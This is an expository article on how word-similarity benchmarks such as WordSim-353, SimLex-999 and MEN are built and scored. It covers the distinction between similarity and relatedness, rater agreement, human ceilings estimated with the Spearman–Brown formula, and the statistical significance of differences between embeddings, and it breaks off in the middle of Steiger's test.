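A model can do well on the similarity subset without capturing similarity. As Hill and colleagues point out, the subset's high-scoring pairs are both similar and related, and its low-scoring pairs are neither. A model that tracks only relatedness would therefore order them correctly. Pairs that are related but not similar, like *clothes–closet*, would reveal the problem, but they are in the relatedness subset, where they have high scores.

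Hill and colleagues consider getting around this by requiring a model to score well on the similarity subset and badly on the relatedness subset. This would rule out a model of pure relatedness. But neither subset has a related but dissimilar pair with a low rating, so the combined test still could not check whether a model rates such pairs as dissimilar.

This is partly a matter of definition, because two words that shared only a topic were classed as "unrelated" if their average rating fell below 5.0. If enough raters took "similarity" literally and gave such a pair a low score, the relatedness subset could not include it.

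Szumlanski and colleagues suspect that raters did mark pairs down in this way. All the WordSim-353 pairs with scores from 9.0 to 10.0 are in the similarity subset, whereas one would expect a scale of pure relatedness to have some dissimilar pairs at the top too. Szumlanski and colleagues also had people rate 122 noun pairs explicitly for relatedness. In this list, Rel-122, half of the ten highest pairs are dissimilar, including *digital camera–photographer* (3.85 out of 4) and *leaves–rake* (3.82). The comparison is only suggestive because the two lists contain different pairs, but it fits the idea that WordSim-353's raters gave high scores for relatedness and kept the very highest for similarity. If so, the relatedness subset doesn't measure relatedness alone either.

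### Re-rating WordSim-353 for similarity

Keeping the pairs and changing the instructions tests the effect of the wording more directly. Hill and colleagues had 100 people rate the WordSim-353 pairs with the instructions and sliders of SimLex-999, and the average score fell from 5.91 to 4.07.

The new and old scores correlated at ρ = 0.76 over the whole list and 0.73 on the similarity subset, but only about 0.37 on the relatedness subset. Since the same 103 unrelated pairs are in both subsets, the difference between 0.73 and 0.37 must come from the remaining pairs. Raters with the new instructions largely agreed with the original raters about how to order the similar pairs, and disagreed about the related ones. This is what one would expect if the original scores for related pairs had rewarded something other than similarity. (One sentence in the paper places the larger fall in ratings in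 the similarity subset. It contradicts the conclusion that Hill and colleagues draw from it, and they probably swapped the two names by mistake.)

The raters and the survey format changed along with the wording. The 2002 raters were a small group with near-native English, while the new ones took a web survey with worked examples more than a decade later. Some of the lower average could reflect the different people or a slider that starts at 0. But these factors would have affected similar and related pairs alike, so they do not easily explain why the two subsets behaved so differently.

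Kliegr and Zamazal, in *Antonyms are similar* (2018), built the datasets needed to separate these influences. They had online workers rate the WordSim-353 pairs under the original guidelines, and collected two more sets of ratings under different definitions of similarity. The three versions used roughly the same method of recruitment but different instructions. The two researchers also produced three Czech versions of SimLex-999, one using its original guidelines, one using those of WordSim-353 and one using new guidelines based on whether one word can replace the other.

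### What the distinction did to model scores

Hill and colleagues tested three sets of embeddings, each trained on roughly 850 million to a billion words of Wikipedia, on WordSim-353, MEN and SimLex-999. Their 2015 results explain why SimLex-999 attracted attention. The last column covers the 333 SimLex-999 pairs with the strongest free association, whose ratings range from 0.23 for *shrink–grow* to 9.80 for *vanish–disappear*.

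| Embeddings | WordSim-353 (ρ) | MEN | SimLex-999 | Most associated 333 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, 2012 | 0.623 | 0.300 | 0.098 | −0.037 |
| Collobert and Weston, 2008 | 0.494 | 0.575 | 0.268 | 0.070 |
| word2vec, 2013 | 0.655 | 0.699 | 0.414 | 0.260 |

Every model does worst on SimLex-999. The 2012 embeddings almost match word2vec on WordSim-353, but on SimLex-999 they score close to what random vectors would get.

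Part of the drop could come from the kinds of words in SimLex-999, since a third of its pairs are verbs or adjectives and WordSim-353 consists mostly of nouns. Word2vec scores about 0.48 on SimLex-999's adjectives, 0.38 on its nouns and 0.27 on its verbs. The verbs lower the overall score, but even on nouns alone the score is far below the 0.655 for WordSim-353.

Hill and colleagues favour the explanation that models mistake association for similarity. The 333 most associated pairs test this, because knowing that two words go together is little help when all the pairs do. All three models scored lower on this group, and two fell to around zero. Some decline was likely anyway, because the group leaves out the unconnected pairs, which are the easiest to place.

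A further comparison, which changes what the model learns from but keeps the same test, supports their explanation. Omer Levy and Yoav Goldberg had modified word2vec to predict words that stand in a grammatical relation to the target, such as the object of a verb, instead of nearby words. This raised the score from 0.414 to 0.446 on SimLex-999 and from 0.260 to 0.347 on its 333 most associated pairs, nearly three times as large an increase. Grammatical contexts evidently helped most where similarity and association differ. Reducing the number of neighbouring words that the model learns from had a negligible effect.

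The distinction between similarity and relatedness doesn't explain every difference in the table. The 2012 embeddings scored 0.300 on MEN, less than half of word2vec's score. MEN's raters judged relatedness, so the embeddings should have done well there if they captured relatedness instead of similarity. Hill and colleagues mention this but do not fully explain it.

### Opposites

WordSim-353 raters were told to count antonyms as similar. SimLex-999 raters judged how close two words were to being synonyms, so antonyms should score low. For 382 of the SimLex-999 pairs, WordNet records a specific relation between the words, and Hill and colleagues averaged the scores for each relation. This table gives the averages for five of the nine relations they compared.

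| Relation in WordNet | Average SimLex-999 score | Average free association (0–10) |
|---|---|---|
| Synonyms | 7.70 | 1.57 |
| A category and its direct member | 6.62 | 1.06 |
| Two members of one category | 4.94 | 0.82 |
| A part and its whole | 3.93 | 0.89 |
| Antonyms | 1.72 | 2.99 |

On average, antonyms have the lowest similarity and the highest association. In the copy of SimLex-999 on Hugging Face, *new–ancient* scores 0.23 and *tiny–huge* scores 0.6, so *clothes–closet*, at 1.96, counts as more similar than either.

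The low score for *tiny–huge* is odd if similarity means shared properties, which was the argument for placing *car–train* above *coffee–cup*. *Tiny* and *huge* both describe size, apply to almost any object, and differ only in their position on one scale. By that standard they are much more alike than a piece of clothing and a piece of furniture. The low score makes sense if similarity means closeness to synonymy, since replacing *tiny* with *huge* reverses what a sentence claims. SimLex-999 uses this second meaning, and its scores are easier to interpret if "similar" is read as "nearly synonymous".

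Kliegr and Zamazal take the opposite view, that antonyms are similar. They propose two new definitions of similarity. One lists the relations that count as similarity, and the other treats words as similar if they are interchangeable. *Hot* and *cold* meet the second definition because both fit naturally into "the soup is too …", even though the meaning changes. Researchers who accept this broader view can test embeddings against Kliegr and Zamazal's re-annotation of WordSim-353.

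Pham, Lazaridou and Baroni (2015), in *A Multitask Objective to Inject Lexical Contrast into Distributional Semantics*, explain that models which learn from contexts have trouble telling antonyms from synonyms because both tend to occur in similar contexts. A model that has learned exactly what the distributional hypothesis predicts will put *tiny* close to *huge*, which helps its score under WordSim-353's instructions and hurts it under SimLex-999's. This would be a serious error in a thesaurus, but a program that only has to recognise that a text discusses size could tolerate it.

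### Members of one category

*Knife* and *fork* are a less clear case than *tiny* and *huge*. They seem alike because they belong to the same small category, but someone who thinks of cutlery as a group may mainly notice how they differ, since one cuts and the other lifts. Hill and colleagues give no rule for such pairs and call their similarity a matter of perspective.

The SimLex-999 instructions gave raters some guidance by presenting *alligator–crocodile* and *frog–toad* as near-synonyms, although each pair consists of two members of one category. *Knife–fork* and *cat–dog* are further apart, and the instructions do not indicate by how much. The average score for this relation is 4.94, almost exactly in the middle of the scale. A model that scores such pairs a little higher or lower than the raters did is not clearly wrong, but its ρ still drops.

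### Words with several senses

*Bank–money* scores 8.5 in WordSim-353, so the raters were thinking of a financial institution. Faruqui and colleagues object that the list allows for only one sense per word and can unfairly penalise a model whose vector reflects a different sense, such as the bank of a river.

A simplified calculation shows how large the effect could be. Suppose the vector for *bank* is an average of two perpendicular vectors of equal length, one financial and one for rivers, weighted by how often each sense appears in the training text, and the vector for *money* points in the financial direction. The cosine between *bank* and *money* is 0.95 if three quarters of the uses are financial, 0.71 if the uses are evenly split, and 0.32 if three quarters concern rivers. Real embeddings are messier, but their scores also depend on how common each sense is in the training text, while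 a rater who sees *money* ignores the river sense.

Hill and colleagues relied on the second word in a pair to make the intended sense clear, and they think few pairs contain a word with genuinely separate meanings. They also observe that the best WordNet-based measures compare every sense of one word with every sense of the other and keep the smallest distance. A rater seems to do something similar with *bank–money*.

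This argument justifies the ratings better than the scoring. People may well agree that *bank* means a financial institution when it is paired with *money*, but a static embedding cannot adjust a word's meaning to the word beside it. Faruqui and colleagues consider the resulting lower score unfair, though it could also be seen as correctly reflecting a real weakness in static embeddings. Either way, the score shows little about how well the model learned the financial sense. Some later datasets avoid this problem by presenting the words in sentences.

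### Judgements that distances cannot reproduce

Cosine similarity is the same in both directions, so a model must give *North Korea–China* the same score as *China–North Korea*. People's judgements can depend on the order. In *Features of Similarity*, Tversky (1977) drew up 21 pairs of countries in which one was more prominent than the other. For this pair, 66 of 69 students preferred the phrasing "North Korea is similar to Red China" to "Red China is similar to North Korea".

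People might prefer one phrasing only out of habit, so Tversky also collected ratings. Two groups of 77 students rated the 21 pairs of countries on a 20-point scale. One group judged, for instance, how similar Poland was to the USSR, and the other how similar the USSR was to Poland. The students gave significantly higher ratings when the less prominent country came first.

He explained the results by treating each thing as a collection of features:

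S(a, b) = θ f(A ∩ B) − α f(A − B) − β f(B − A)

A and B are the sets of features that a and b have, and f gives the weight of a set of features. The first term covers the features they share, the second those that only a has, and the third those that only b has. The constants θ, α and β set how much each term counts. When people are asked "how similar is a to b?", they focus on a, so α is larger than β and the features that only a has count more than those that only b has.

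For example, suppose two countries share five features, the smaller one has two features the larger one lacks, and the larger one has six the smaller one lacks. Each feature has a weight of 1, and θ = 1, α = 0.5 and β = 0.25. The similarity of the smaller country to the larger is 5 − 1 − 1.5 = 2.5. In the other direction it is 5 − 3 − 0.5 = 1.5. If α equals β, the two results are the same.

*Similar and similar concepts*, a reply to Tversky, reports five experiments that suggest word order may cause the asymmetry. The same apparent asymmetry arose for 20 English expressions that seem symmetrical by definition, including *equal* and *identical*. If people see a difference even between "a is identical to b" and "b is identical to a", the concept of similarity may be symmetrical too.

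Word order cannot explain all of Tversky's evidence, though, because one experiment used no sentences. People saw two block letters flash briefly on a screen and indicated whether they were the same. When the shape of one letter contained the shape of the other, as E contains F, people mistook the smaller letter for a larger standard 17.1% of the time, but the larger letter for a smaller standard only 12.4% of the time. But confusing two shapes is different from judging two meanings, so the case for asymmetry in word similarity rests mainly on the disputed ratings.

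Asymmetry in similarity judgments probably does little practical harm to the benchmarks. They store one score per pair, so a model could not score higher by representing the direction of a comparison. Raters for RG-65 and SimLex-999 answered questions about the two words together, and Tversky expected symmetrical answers to questions of that form. He also accepted that symmetry holds in many situations and is a useful approximation in many others.

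Tversky described a second mismatch between judgements and distances. Two points that are both very close to a third cannot be far from each other, but similarity judgements don't always follow this rule. Jamaica resembles Cuba because they are neighbours, and in 1977 Cuba resembled Russia because of its politics, but Jamaica and Russia had little in common.

The same limit applies to the angles between word vectors. If *jaguar* has a cosine of 0.9 with both *cat* and *car*, then *cat* and *car* must have a cosine of at least 2 × 0.9² − 1 = 0.62, however little they resemble each other. If both cosines are only 0.7, the minimum drops to about −0.02, so *cat* and *car* can be unrelated. Embeddings can therefore rank both *jaguar* pairs highly without much distortion, as long as the cosines are moderate.

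### Similar for what purpose?

Separating similarity from relatedness assumes that each has a correct value for any two words. Batchkarov, Kober and colleagues reject this assumption in *A Critique of Word Similarity as a Method for Evaluating Distributional Semantic Models* (2016). They argue that every application defines its own kind of similarity, so words are not similar or dissimilar in themselves.

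Their example uses two phrases about theatre, "good acting" and "cluttered set". A program that decides whether a review is favourable must keep them apart, because the first is praise and the second is a complaint. A program that picks out theatre news should treat them as nearly equivalent, because both are strong signs of the topic. No single distance between the phrases would suit both programs.

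Batchkarov and colleagues also compare scores across datasets, after converting them to a scale from 0 to 1. *Chicken–rice* scores 0.14 in SimLex-999 and 0.68 in MEN, and *man–woman* scores 0.33 and 0.84. This supports the objection less than the theatre example does, because the raters of the two datasets answered different questions. Their scores could differ this much even if similarity and relatedness were both well defined.

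The SimLex-999 ratings are the main evidence that people can separate similarity from relatedness. Hill and colleagues report that untrained people applied one notion of similarity consistently to nouns, verbs and adjectives. Most participants left comments at the end, and 78% of these described the test as clear, easy or something similar. A new group given the same instructions also separated similar pairs from merely related ones when re-rating WordSim-353.

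However, the instructions and checkpoint questions had steered participants towards this notion. The later removal of raters who disagreed with the majority also made the results look more consistent. The results show that people can learn to judge closeness to synonymy within minutes, but not that this is what people mean by similarity when they have no instructions.

Consistent ratings also don't count against the idea that similarity depends on use. Tversky supposed that people know a great deal about any object and select a short list of features relevant to the task at hand. If so, 400 people given the same task should select much the same features and give much the same ratings. Given a different task, they would select other features and might agree just as well. Both sides therefore predict consistent ratings, so the evidence from SimLex-999 cannot settle the dispute.

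The two positions are also closer in practice than they sound. Hill and colleagues recommend models of similarity for building dictionaries and thesauri and for machine translation, but expect models of association to suit other work better, such as sorting texts by topic. Faruqui and colleagues also consider it useful to separate similarity from association, but find it unclear which one a word vector should capture. Someone building a thesaurus therefore has a reason to start with SimLex-999, while someone sorting news stories by topic has a reason to prefer MEN, even if the chosen model puts *chicken* next to *rice*.

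## How far do human raters agree, and how high could a model score?

Raters given the same instructions still disagree. Batchkarov and colleagues point out that the 13 raters who scored *tiger–cat* for WordSim-353 gave it anywhere from 5 to 9 on the ten-point scale, and the published score of 7.35 is the average. This disagreement limits how well any model can match the ratings, because they are partly random. The highest score a model could reach given this noise is the benchmark's ceiling, which researchers have often estimated far too low.

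### Agreement between individual raters

Researchers usually measure agreement by computing Spearman's ρ between the scores of each pair of raters and averaging the results. Hill and colleagues calculated this average for WordSim-353 and for several parts of SimLex-999.

| Word pairs | Average ρ between two raters |
|---|---|
| WordSim-353 | 0.61 |
| SimLex-999, all pairs | 0.67 |
| SimLex-999 adjectives | 0.79 |
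| SimLex-999 verbs | 0.72 |
| SimLex-999 nouns | 0.61 |
| SimLex-999 abstract words | 0.70 |
| SimLex-999 concrete words | 0.61 |

Hill and colleagues expected people to agree more about concrete words than abstract ones, but found the reverse. They were also unsure why people agreed more about adjectives than nouns. Their best guess is that many adjective pairs lie on a single scale, such as *freezing*, *cold*, *warm*, *hot*, which makes distances easier to judge, while nouns are connected in more varied ways.

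MEN has no comparable figure, because its raters chose between word pairs instead of scoring them. But two of its creators separately scored all 3,000 pairs on a seven-point scale, and their scores correlated at ρ = 0.68. Hill and colleagues suspect that ordinary raters would agree less than these two experts. The experts differed by more than two points on 313 pairs, and by as much as six on some. Batchkarov and colleagues infer from the pattern of scores that the two used the scale more like a three-point one.

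Agreement also depends on which pairs are on the list. Two raters who are each off by a point or so will still both put *gem–jewel* above *cord–smile*, but they may well order two middling pairs differently. A list with many synonyms and unconnected pairs therefore produces higher correlations than a list of middling pairs, even if the raters are equally careful. Figures that Mohammad and Hirst collected fit this pattern. German speakers agreed at r = 0.81 on a translation of RG-65, but only at 0.69 on 350 German pairs with several parts of speech and looser connections. The slightly higher agreement on SimLex-999 than on WordSim-353 is therefore weak evidence that SimLex-999's instructions were clearer.

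### Comparing word similarity with other labelling tasks

Batchkarov and colleagues wanted to know whether these figures are low by the standards of language research. Other tasks mostly ask people to choose a category, such as whether a review is positive or negative, and researchers measure agreement on them with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p₀ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here p₀ is the share of items on which two people agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. If two people agree on 80% of items and would agree on 50% by chance, κ is 0.3/0.5 = 0.6.

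To calculate κ for word similarity, Batchkarov and colleagues cut the rating scale into equal bins and treated each bin as a category. With two bins, WordSim-353 scores from 0 to 5 form one category and scores from 5 to 10 the other. They tried two to five bins, and compared the WordSim-353 raters both with each other and with the average. The mean κ ranged from 0.21 to 0.62. (They mention 91 pairs of judges, but 13 judges form only 78 pairs. Fourteen would form 91, so the column of averages may have slipped in as an extra judge.)

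Published agreement is higher for other tasks. Batchkarov and colleagues cite 0.91 for sorting opinions into two classes, 0.84 for sorting texts into five, 0.8 for labelling utterances in conversation from a set of 42 labels, and 0.7 for deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

But the conversion exaggerates the difference. With two bins, scores of 4.9 and 5.1 count as disagreement, while 5.1 and 10 count as agreement. Kappa also falls as the number of bins rises, and nothing in the data determines the right number, as Batchkarov and colleagues acknowledge. In a simplified case where ratings follow a bell curve and the boundary runs through the middle, two raters whose scores correlate at 0.61 would have a κ of only 0.42. To reach 0.8, they would have to correlate at 0.95.

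The comparison still suggests that one person's similarity rating is less reliable than one person's label on many other tasks. But word-similarity benchmarks use ratings averaged over a dozen or more people, and the reliability of those averages is a separate question.

### Did models pass the human ceiling?

Models can score higher than the agreement between raters, which language researchers commonly took as the upper limit. By that standard, models had more or less mastered WordSim-353 by 2012, when Huang and colleagues reported a ρ of 0.713, compared with 0.611 between two raters. (Hill and colleagues got only 0.623 from the same group's published vectors.) *Card-660* (2018), which introduces a benchmark of rare words, describes the low agreement on existing datasets as "a performance ceiling which is easily surpassed by many existing models".

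The comparison is mistaken because 0.611 measures how well one person's scores match another's, while a model's score measures how well it matches an average. Each person's scores contain slips and quirks, many of which cancel out in an average, so the average is easier to match, for a person as well as a model.

Hill and colleagues recognised this and calculated a fairer figure, the correlation between each WordSim-353 rater and the average of all the others. It came to 0.756, slightly above the best model they considered. This is still not a ceiling, because it shows how well a typical individual does, and a model could do better. Conde, Grandury and colleagues (2025), in *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox*, interpret human agreement more carefully. They write that if a model's correlation with human data is indistinguishable from the correlation between humans, its ratings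 may be able to stand in for one person's.

### How reliable is an average?

The actual ceiling follows from a simple model of rating. Suppose each pair has a true value, meaning the average score that an unlimited number of similar raters would give it. Each rating is this true value plus an error. Let V be the variance of the true values across the pairs on the list, and E the variance of the errors. If errors are independent, the correlation between two raters is

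r = V / (V + E)

Averaging over k raters leaves the true values unchanged but divides the variance of the errors by k. The reliability of the average, which is the correlation to expect between the averages of two separate groups of k raters, is therefore

Rₖ = V / (V + E/k) = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

This is the Spearman–Brown formula. For WordSim-353's first set of pairs, r = 0.611 and k = 13, so the reliability is 7.94/8.33 = 0.95. With the second set's 16 raters, it is 0.96.

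A perfect model would produce the true values, so only the published averages would contain errors. Its correlation with those averages would be the square root of their reliability. For WordSim-353, a reliability of about 0.95 gives a ceiling of about 0.98. For SimLex-999, r = 0.67 and at least 36 raters per pair give a reliability of 0.987 and a ceiling of about 0.99.

By the same reasoning, the expected correlation between the average ratings of m people and those of k others is √(Rₘ × Rₖ). This table applies the formula to WordSim-353, with published scores averaged over 13 raters.

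| New raters averaged together | Expected correlation with the published scores |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 0.85 |
| 3 | 0.89 |
| 5 | 0.92 |
| 13 | 0.95 |
| Unlimited | 0.98 |

The score of 0.713, which seemed to surpass human agreement, is lower than the expected score for a single person. A 2012 system that combined two methods of measuring relatedness scored 0.841, just below the expected score for two people. Hill and colleagues had found it odd that models could reach human level on the benchmark when nobody could use them to produce a reliable thesaurus automatically. This is much less odd when the models' scores are compared with 0.98.

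Trott (2024), in *Large Language Models and the Wisdom of Small Crowds*, measured this kind of equivalence directly for GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI. New participants rated words for properties such as concreteness, and Trott averaged their ratings in groups of increasing size until a group matched the published scores as well as GPT-4 did. This took more than one person on all four datasets, and only two on some. SimLex-999 was not among the four, but *Can large language models help augment English psycholinguistic datasets?* (Trott, 2024) reports that GPT-4's answers to the SimLex-999 instructions correlate with the human averages at 0.86. By the formula, one SimLex-999 rater should reach 0.81 and two averaged together 0.89, so GPT-4 falls between them. GPT-4 wrote these ratings in reply to a prompt; they were not cosines between its vectors.

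A model's correlation with the average relatedness scores collected by Szumlanski and colleagues could reach about 0.97. This estimate is worked backwards from the correlation between individual raters and those averages, which was 0.77, with 14 to 22 people rating each pair. Szumlanski and colleagues conclude that a good computational measure might only approach 0.77, but that figure reflects how well one person matches the average. They also conclude that people's ideas of relatedness vary more than their ideas of similarity, because individuals had reached 0.90 in an earlier similarity experiment by Philip Resnik. That is plausible, although the two experiments used different word pairs and Resnik's ten raters were graduate students and researchers who probably knew the technical meaning of similarity.

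### How far to trust the formula

The calculation assumes that raters are interchangeable, that their errors are independent, and that a formula for linear correlation also works for rankings. None of these assumptions holds exactly. Some raters are more careful than others, and two people may make the same mistake about an unfamiliar word. Ranks also behave differently from raw scores, especially when many ratings are tied.

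The formula also predicts how well one rater agrees with the average of the rest, which can be checked against the data. For WordSim-353 it predicts about 0.76, and Hill and colleagues observed 0.756. For SimLex-999 it predicts 0.81, and the observed figure is 0.78. The approximation therefore seems to be off by a few hundredths at most, far too little to lower the ceiling to 0.61 or 0.67.

For the similarity subset of WordSim-353, Hill and colleagues report agreement of 0.667 between two raters but only 0.651 between one rater and the average. By the formula, the second figure should be around 0.80, because an average contains less noise than an individual's scores. One of the two figures is probably a mistake, and the claim that models had already passed human performance on this subset relies on both.

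Agreement within one group of raters cannot reveal errors that the whole group shares. If all 13 people misunderstood an instruction in the same way, their ratings would agree closely and the formula would count the misunderstanding as part of the true value. A ceiling of 0.98 means that a model could, in principle, match the opinions of people like these raters almost perfectly, whether or not those opinions measure similarity.

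### What RG-65's 0.85 refers to

Hill and colleagues also argue that models have passed human agreement on RG-65, but the human figure they use measures how consistent raters were with themselves. They compare a 2011 model's Pearson correlation of 0.86 with an inter-annotator agreement of 0.85, which they attribute to Rubenstein and Goodenough. The 0.85 comes from the repeat test, in which people rated 36 of the pairs again after two weeks. Mohammad and Hirst explain that the 1965 study did not report agreement between raters.

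The agreement between individual RG-65 raters can only be estimated, but it is probably near 0.8. The average scores of the two original groups, of 15 and 36 people, correlated at 0.99. Allowing for rounding, the formula implies a correlation between two individuals of 0.76 to 0.90. Resnik's result on the Miller–Charles pairs implies roughly 0.8, and the German translation of RG-65 produced 0.81.

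With 51 raters, the ceiling is therefore above 0.99. A single rater should correlate with the average at about 0.89, so the 2011 model, at 0.86, probably did worse than a typical rater. A difference of 0.03 could easily be chance on a list of only 65 pairs, but the result is no evidence that the model had reached the benchmark's ceiling.

### Random errors and real differences of opinion

The formula treats any difference between a rater and the average as error. Some of this error is random, such as a careless click or an arbitrary choice between 6 and 7, but some comes from lasting differences between people. When rating "tiger" and "cat", one person may think of tigers as big cats, while another thinks of a predator and a pet.

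Averaging reduces random errors, bringing the score closer to what each rater would say on reflection. But when raters hold different views, the average may match none of them. If half the raters give a pair 9 and half give it 3, its score is 6, and a model that consistently follows either view loses points. *Precedent–antecedent* in WordSim-353 may be such a pair. Its mean is 6.04, but individual ratings run from 0 to 9.5, according to Welty, Paritosh and Aroyo (2019), in *Metrology for AI*. The raters had near-native rather than native English, so some may also not have known the word *antecedent*.

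The best way to separate the two is to have the same people rate the pairs again, which is what the misquoted 0.85 measures for RG-65. If raters correlated with their own earlier ratings at 0.85 and with other people at about 0.8, inconsistency within each person can account for most of the disagreement between people. People seem to judge the similarity of everyday nouns in much the same way but rate it imprecisely, at least when the pairs range from synonyms to unconnected words. The estimate is rough because the two figures come from different sets of pairs. WordSim-353 and SimLex-999 have no comparable repeat test, and real differences between people could well be larger on lists with proper names or many related but dissimilar words.

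#### What removing raters does to agreement

Excluding raters who differ from the majority can raise average agreement without anyone changing their ratings. Suppose 40 of 50 raters correlate with each other at 0.70, while each of the other ten correlates with every other rater at 0.30. The average over all pairs is 0.55, and it rises to 0.70 when the ten are excluded.

SimLex-999's agreement figure of 0.67 apparently covers only the raters Hill and colleagues kept, so part of its advantage over WordSim-353 may come from removing the others. Szumlanski and colleagues also excluded 19 of their 92 participants, for straying too often from the average, before calculating their figure of 0.77.

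Removing raters affects the ceiling much less. In the invented example, the formula gives 0.992 with all 50 raters and 0.995 with the remaining 40, because an average over that many people is reliable either way. But the removals may change what the average represents. Dropping the ten improves the scores if they were clicking at random. If they shared a different but reasonable idea of similarity, the scores no longer reflect it, and readers can't tell this from the higher agreement figure.

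### Collecting the ratings again

Having new people rate the same pairs tests the scores more strictly than any calculation from the original ratings. The RG-65 scores held up well on the 30 Miller–Charles pairs, for which three new sets of ratings correlated with earlier ones at 0.95 to 0.97. These results don't cover the other 35 pairs in RG-65.

Welty and colleagues repeated all of WordSim-353 with 50 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, using the original guidelines and collecting 13 ratings for each pair. Their study applies metrology, the science of measurement, to benchmarks, and treats a dataset as an instrument whose precision users should know. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that works with more than two raters and with numerical scales, was 0.59 for both the original and the new raters.

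The new averages correlated with the old ones at ρ = 0.87. (A table in the paper shows lower figures, but these repeat the scores of three automatic systems from another table.) Random error alone should have produced a correlation of about 0.95, so the two groups must have differed systematically. One reason is that the news had changed. The average for *Arafat–peace* fell from 6.73 to 1.19, and the new raters were far more divided about *Maradona–football*, with a standard deviation of 3.56 instead of 1.13. Many of the pairs that changed most contain proper names, while *Harvard–Yale* is the only such pair among the 50 that changed least. The average for *situation–conclusion*, which contains no proper names, only moved from 4.81 to 4.80.

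The new collection method may also have contributed. Each worker rated only part of the list, so a pair could score higher because its raters happened to be more generous. Still, the change was smaller than the one caused by the SimLex-999 instructions, which had lowered the correlation with the original scores to 0.76.

The correlation of 0.87 between the old and new averages suggests a second, lower ceiling. If both averages share a common core and depart from it about equally, a model that captured only the core would score about √0.87 = 0.93 on either version. To score 0.98 on the original list, it would also have to reproduce the particular views of a few people around 2002, for example on Yasser Arafat. The estimate is rough, but 0.93 is a more sensible target for a model meant to represent English in general.

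#### How precise is the order of the pairs?

Welty and colleagues draw a much more pessimistic conclusion from the spread of the ratings, which have an average standard deviation of 1.7 points per WordSim-353 pair. They describe the ranking as nearly meaningless because so many pairs are statistically equivalent to their neighbours. They are right about neighbours, since the 353 scores lie within a ten-point range and adjacent scores are typically about 0.03 apart.

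But 1.7 points is the spread of individual ratings. The uncertainty of an average over 13 people is 1.7/√13, or about 0.47 points. An error of that size can change the order of pairs with similar scores, but it is far too small to confuse pairs at opposite ends of the list. Spearman's ρ depends mostly on the larger differences, so the whole ranking can have a reliability of 0.95 even though adjacent pairs could easily swap places.

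In the same study, Welty and colleagues chose 200 sets of two word pairs from WordSim-353 and asked 13 people per set which pair was more similar, or whether they were equally similar. The answers matched the order of the published scores about 75% of the time over all the sets, and 95% of the time when the scores were at least 1.8 points apart. *Computer–keyboard* and *planet–sun*, for instance, differ by 0.4 points in WordSim-353, but 80% of raters called the two pairs equally similar. Just over half of all possible comparisons between WordSim-353 pairs have a gap larger than 1.8 points.

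Welty and colleagues also scored four older systems against the original ratings and two new collections. The developers of all four presented them as measures of word relatedness.

| Human ratings | ESA (ρ) | TSA | CLEAR | CLEAR and TSA combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.739 | 0.784 | 0.810 | 0.841 |
| First new collection | 0.643 | 0.706 | 0.715 | 0.748 |
| Second new collection | 0.563 | 0.635 | 0.642 | 0.670 |

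The order of the systems is the same in every row, but the worst system's score on the original ratings is higher than the best system's score on the second new collection. Random error cannot explain the drop in the first new collection, because its raters agreed with each other as well as the original raters did. Changes in people's opinions probably account for some of the drop, and years of developing systems against the original ratings may also have contributed. Two models' scores on WordSim-353 are therefore comparable only if both use the same human ratings.

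## How large must a difference between two embeddings be to count?

Even when everyone uses the same human ratings, part of a model's score is luck. A model may happen to have good vectors for the 65 pairs in RG-65 but score lower on 65 other pairs of the same kind. This sampling error shrinks as the list gets longer.

### How much a score depends on the choice of pairs

Batchkarov and colleagues measured the sampling error with the bootstrap, which imitates drawing up new lists by resampling the existing one. For RG-65, they drew 65 pairs at random, putting each one back before the next draw, so some pairs appeared more than once and typically more than a third were missing. They computed ρ on the new list and repeated this 500 times for each of five benchmarks.

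The word2vec vectors, trained on Wikipedia, stayed the same throughout, so the 500 scores differ only because of the choice of pairs. Batchkarov and colleagues also ran the procedure with random numbers in place of the learned vectors.

| Benchmark | Pairs | Mean ρ | Standard deviation | Lowest and highest ρ | Lowest and highest ρ, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miller–Charles | 30 | 0.71 | 0.12 | 0.29, 0.95 | −0.53, 0.55 |
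| RG-65 | 65 | 0.72 | 0.06 | 0.50, 0.87 | −0.28, 0.41 |
| WordSim-353 | 353 | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.53, 0.75 | −0.24, 0.10 |
| SimLex-999 | 999 | 0.31 | 0.03 | 0.23, 0.39 | −0.09, 0.12 |
| MEN | 3,000 | 0.67 | 0.01 | 0.64, 0.70 | −0.08, 0.04 |

The same vectors can score very well or poorly on the Miller–Charles pairs. Meaningless vectors scored as high as 0.41 on one version of RG-65, which is higher than the real vectors ever scored on SimLex-999.

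The lowest and highest of 500 scores are extreme cases, so a 95% confidence interval is more useful. The Fisher transformation gives an approximate one without any resampling. It converts ρ to a quantity z whose sampling error is nearly the same at every level of ρ:

z = ½ ln((1 + ρ) / (1 − ρ))

The standard error of z is about √(1.06 / (n − 3)), where n is the number of pairs and the factor 1.06 allows for the use of ranks. The interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of z, and reversing the transformation turns both ends back into correlations. For RG-65, a ρ of 0.72 gives z = 0.908 with a standard error of 0.131. The interval for z is 0.651 to 1.164, which corresponds to a ρ between 0.57 and 0.82.

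The same calculation gives 0.57 to 0.70 for WordSim-353, 0.25 to 0.37 for SimLex-999 and 0.65 to 0.69 for MEN. SimLex-999 has nearly three times as many pairs as WordSim-353, but its interval is almost as wide because low correlations are less certain than high ones. Halving the width of the interval at a given ρ takes about four times as many pairs.

These intervals are probably too narrow, because the formula assumes that the pairs are independent, but many pairs on these lists share a word, such as *tiger* in WordSim-353. The bootstrap has the same weakness, since it draws each pair independently. Neither method accounts for the effect of using different raters.

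### Comparing two models on the same pairs

Swivel, an embedding method from 2016, differed from word2vec by less than 0.02 on WordSim-353, SimLex-999 and MEN. Batchkarov and colleagues suspect from their bootstrap results that such differences are not statistically significant. But the spread of each model's score overstates the uncertainty of the difference between them, because when a list happens to be easy, both models score higher and the gap changes much less than either score. A gap of nearly 0.02 on MEN could well be significant.

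A paired test takes this shared luck into account. The usual choice is Steiger's test (1980), which uses each model's correlation with the human ratings and the correlation between the two models' scores.

Z = (z₁ − z₂) √(n − 3) / √(2 − 2s)

Here z₁ and z₂ are the Fisher transformations of the two models' scores, and s measures how much of their sampling error they share. If m is the average of the two models' correlations with the human ratings and r is the correlation between the models, then

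s = [r(1 − 2m²) − ½m²(1 − 2m² − r²)] / (1 − m²)²

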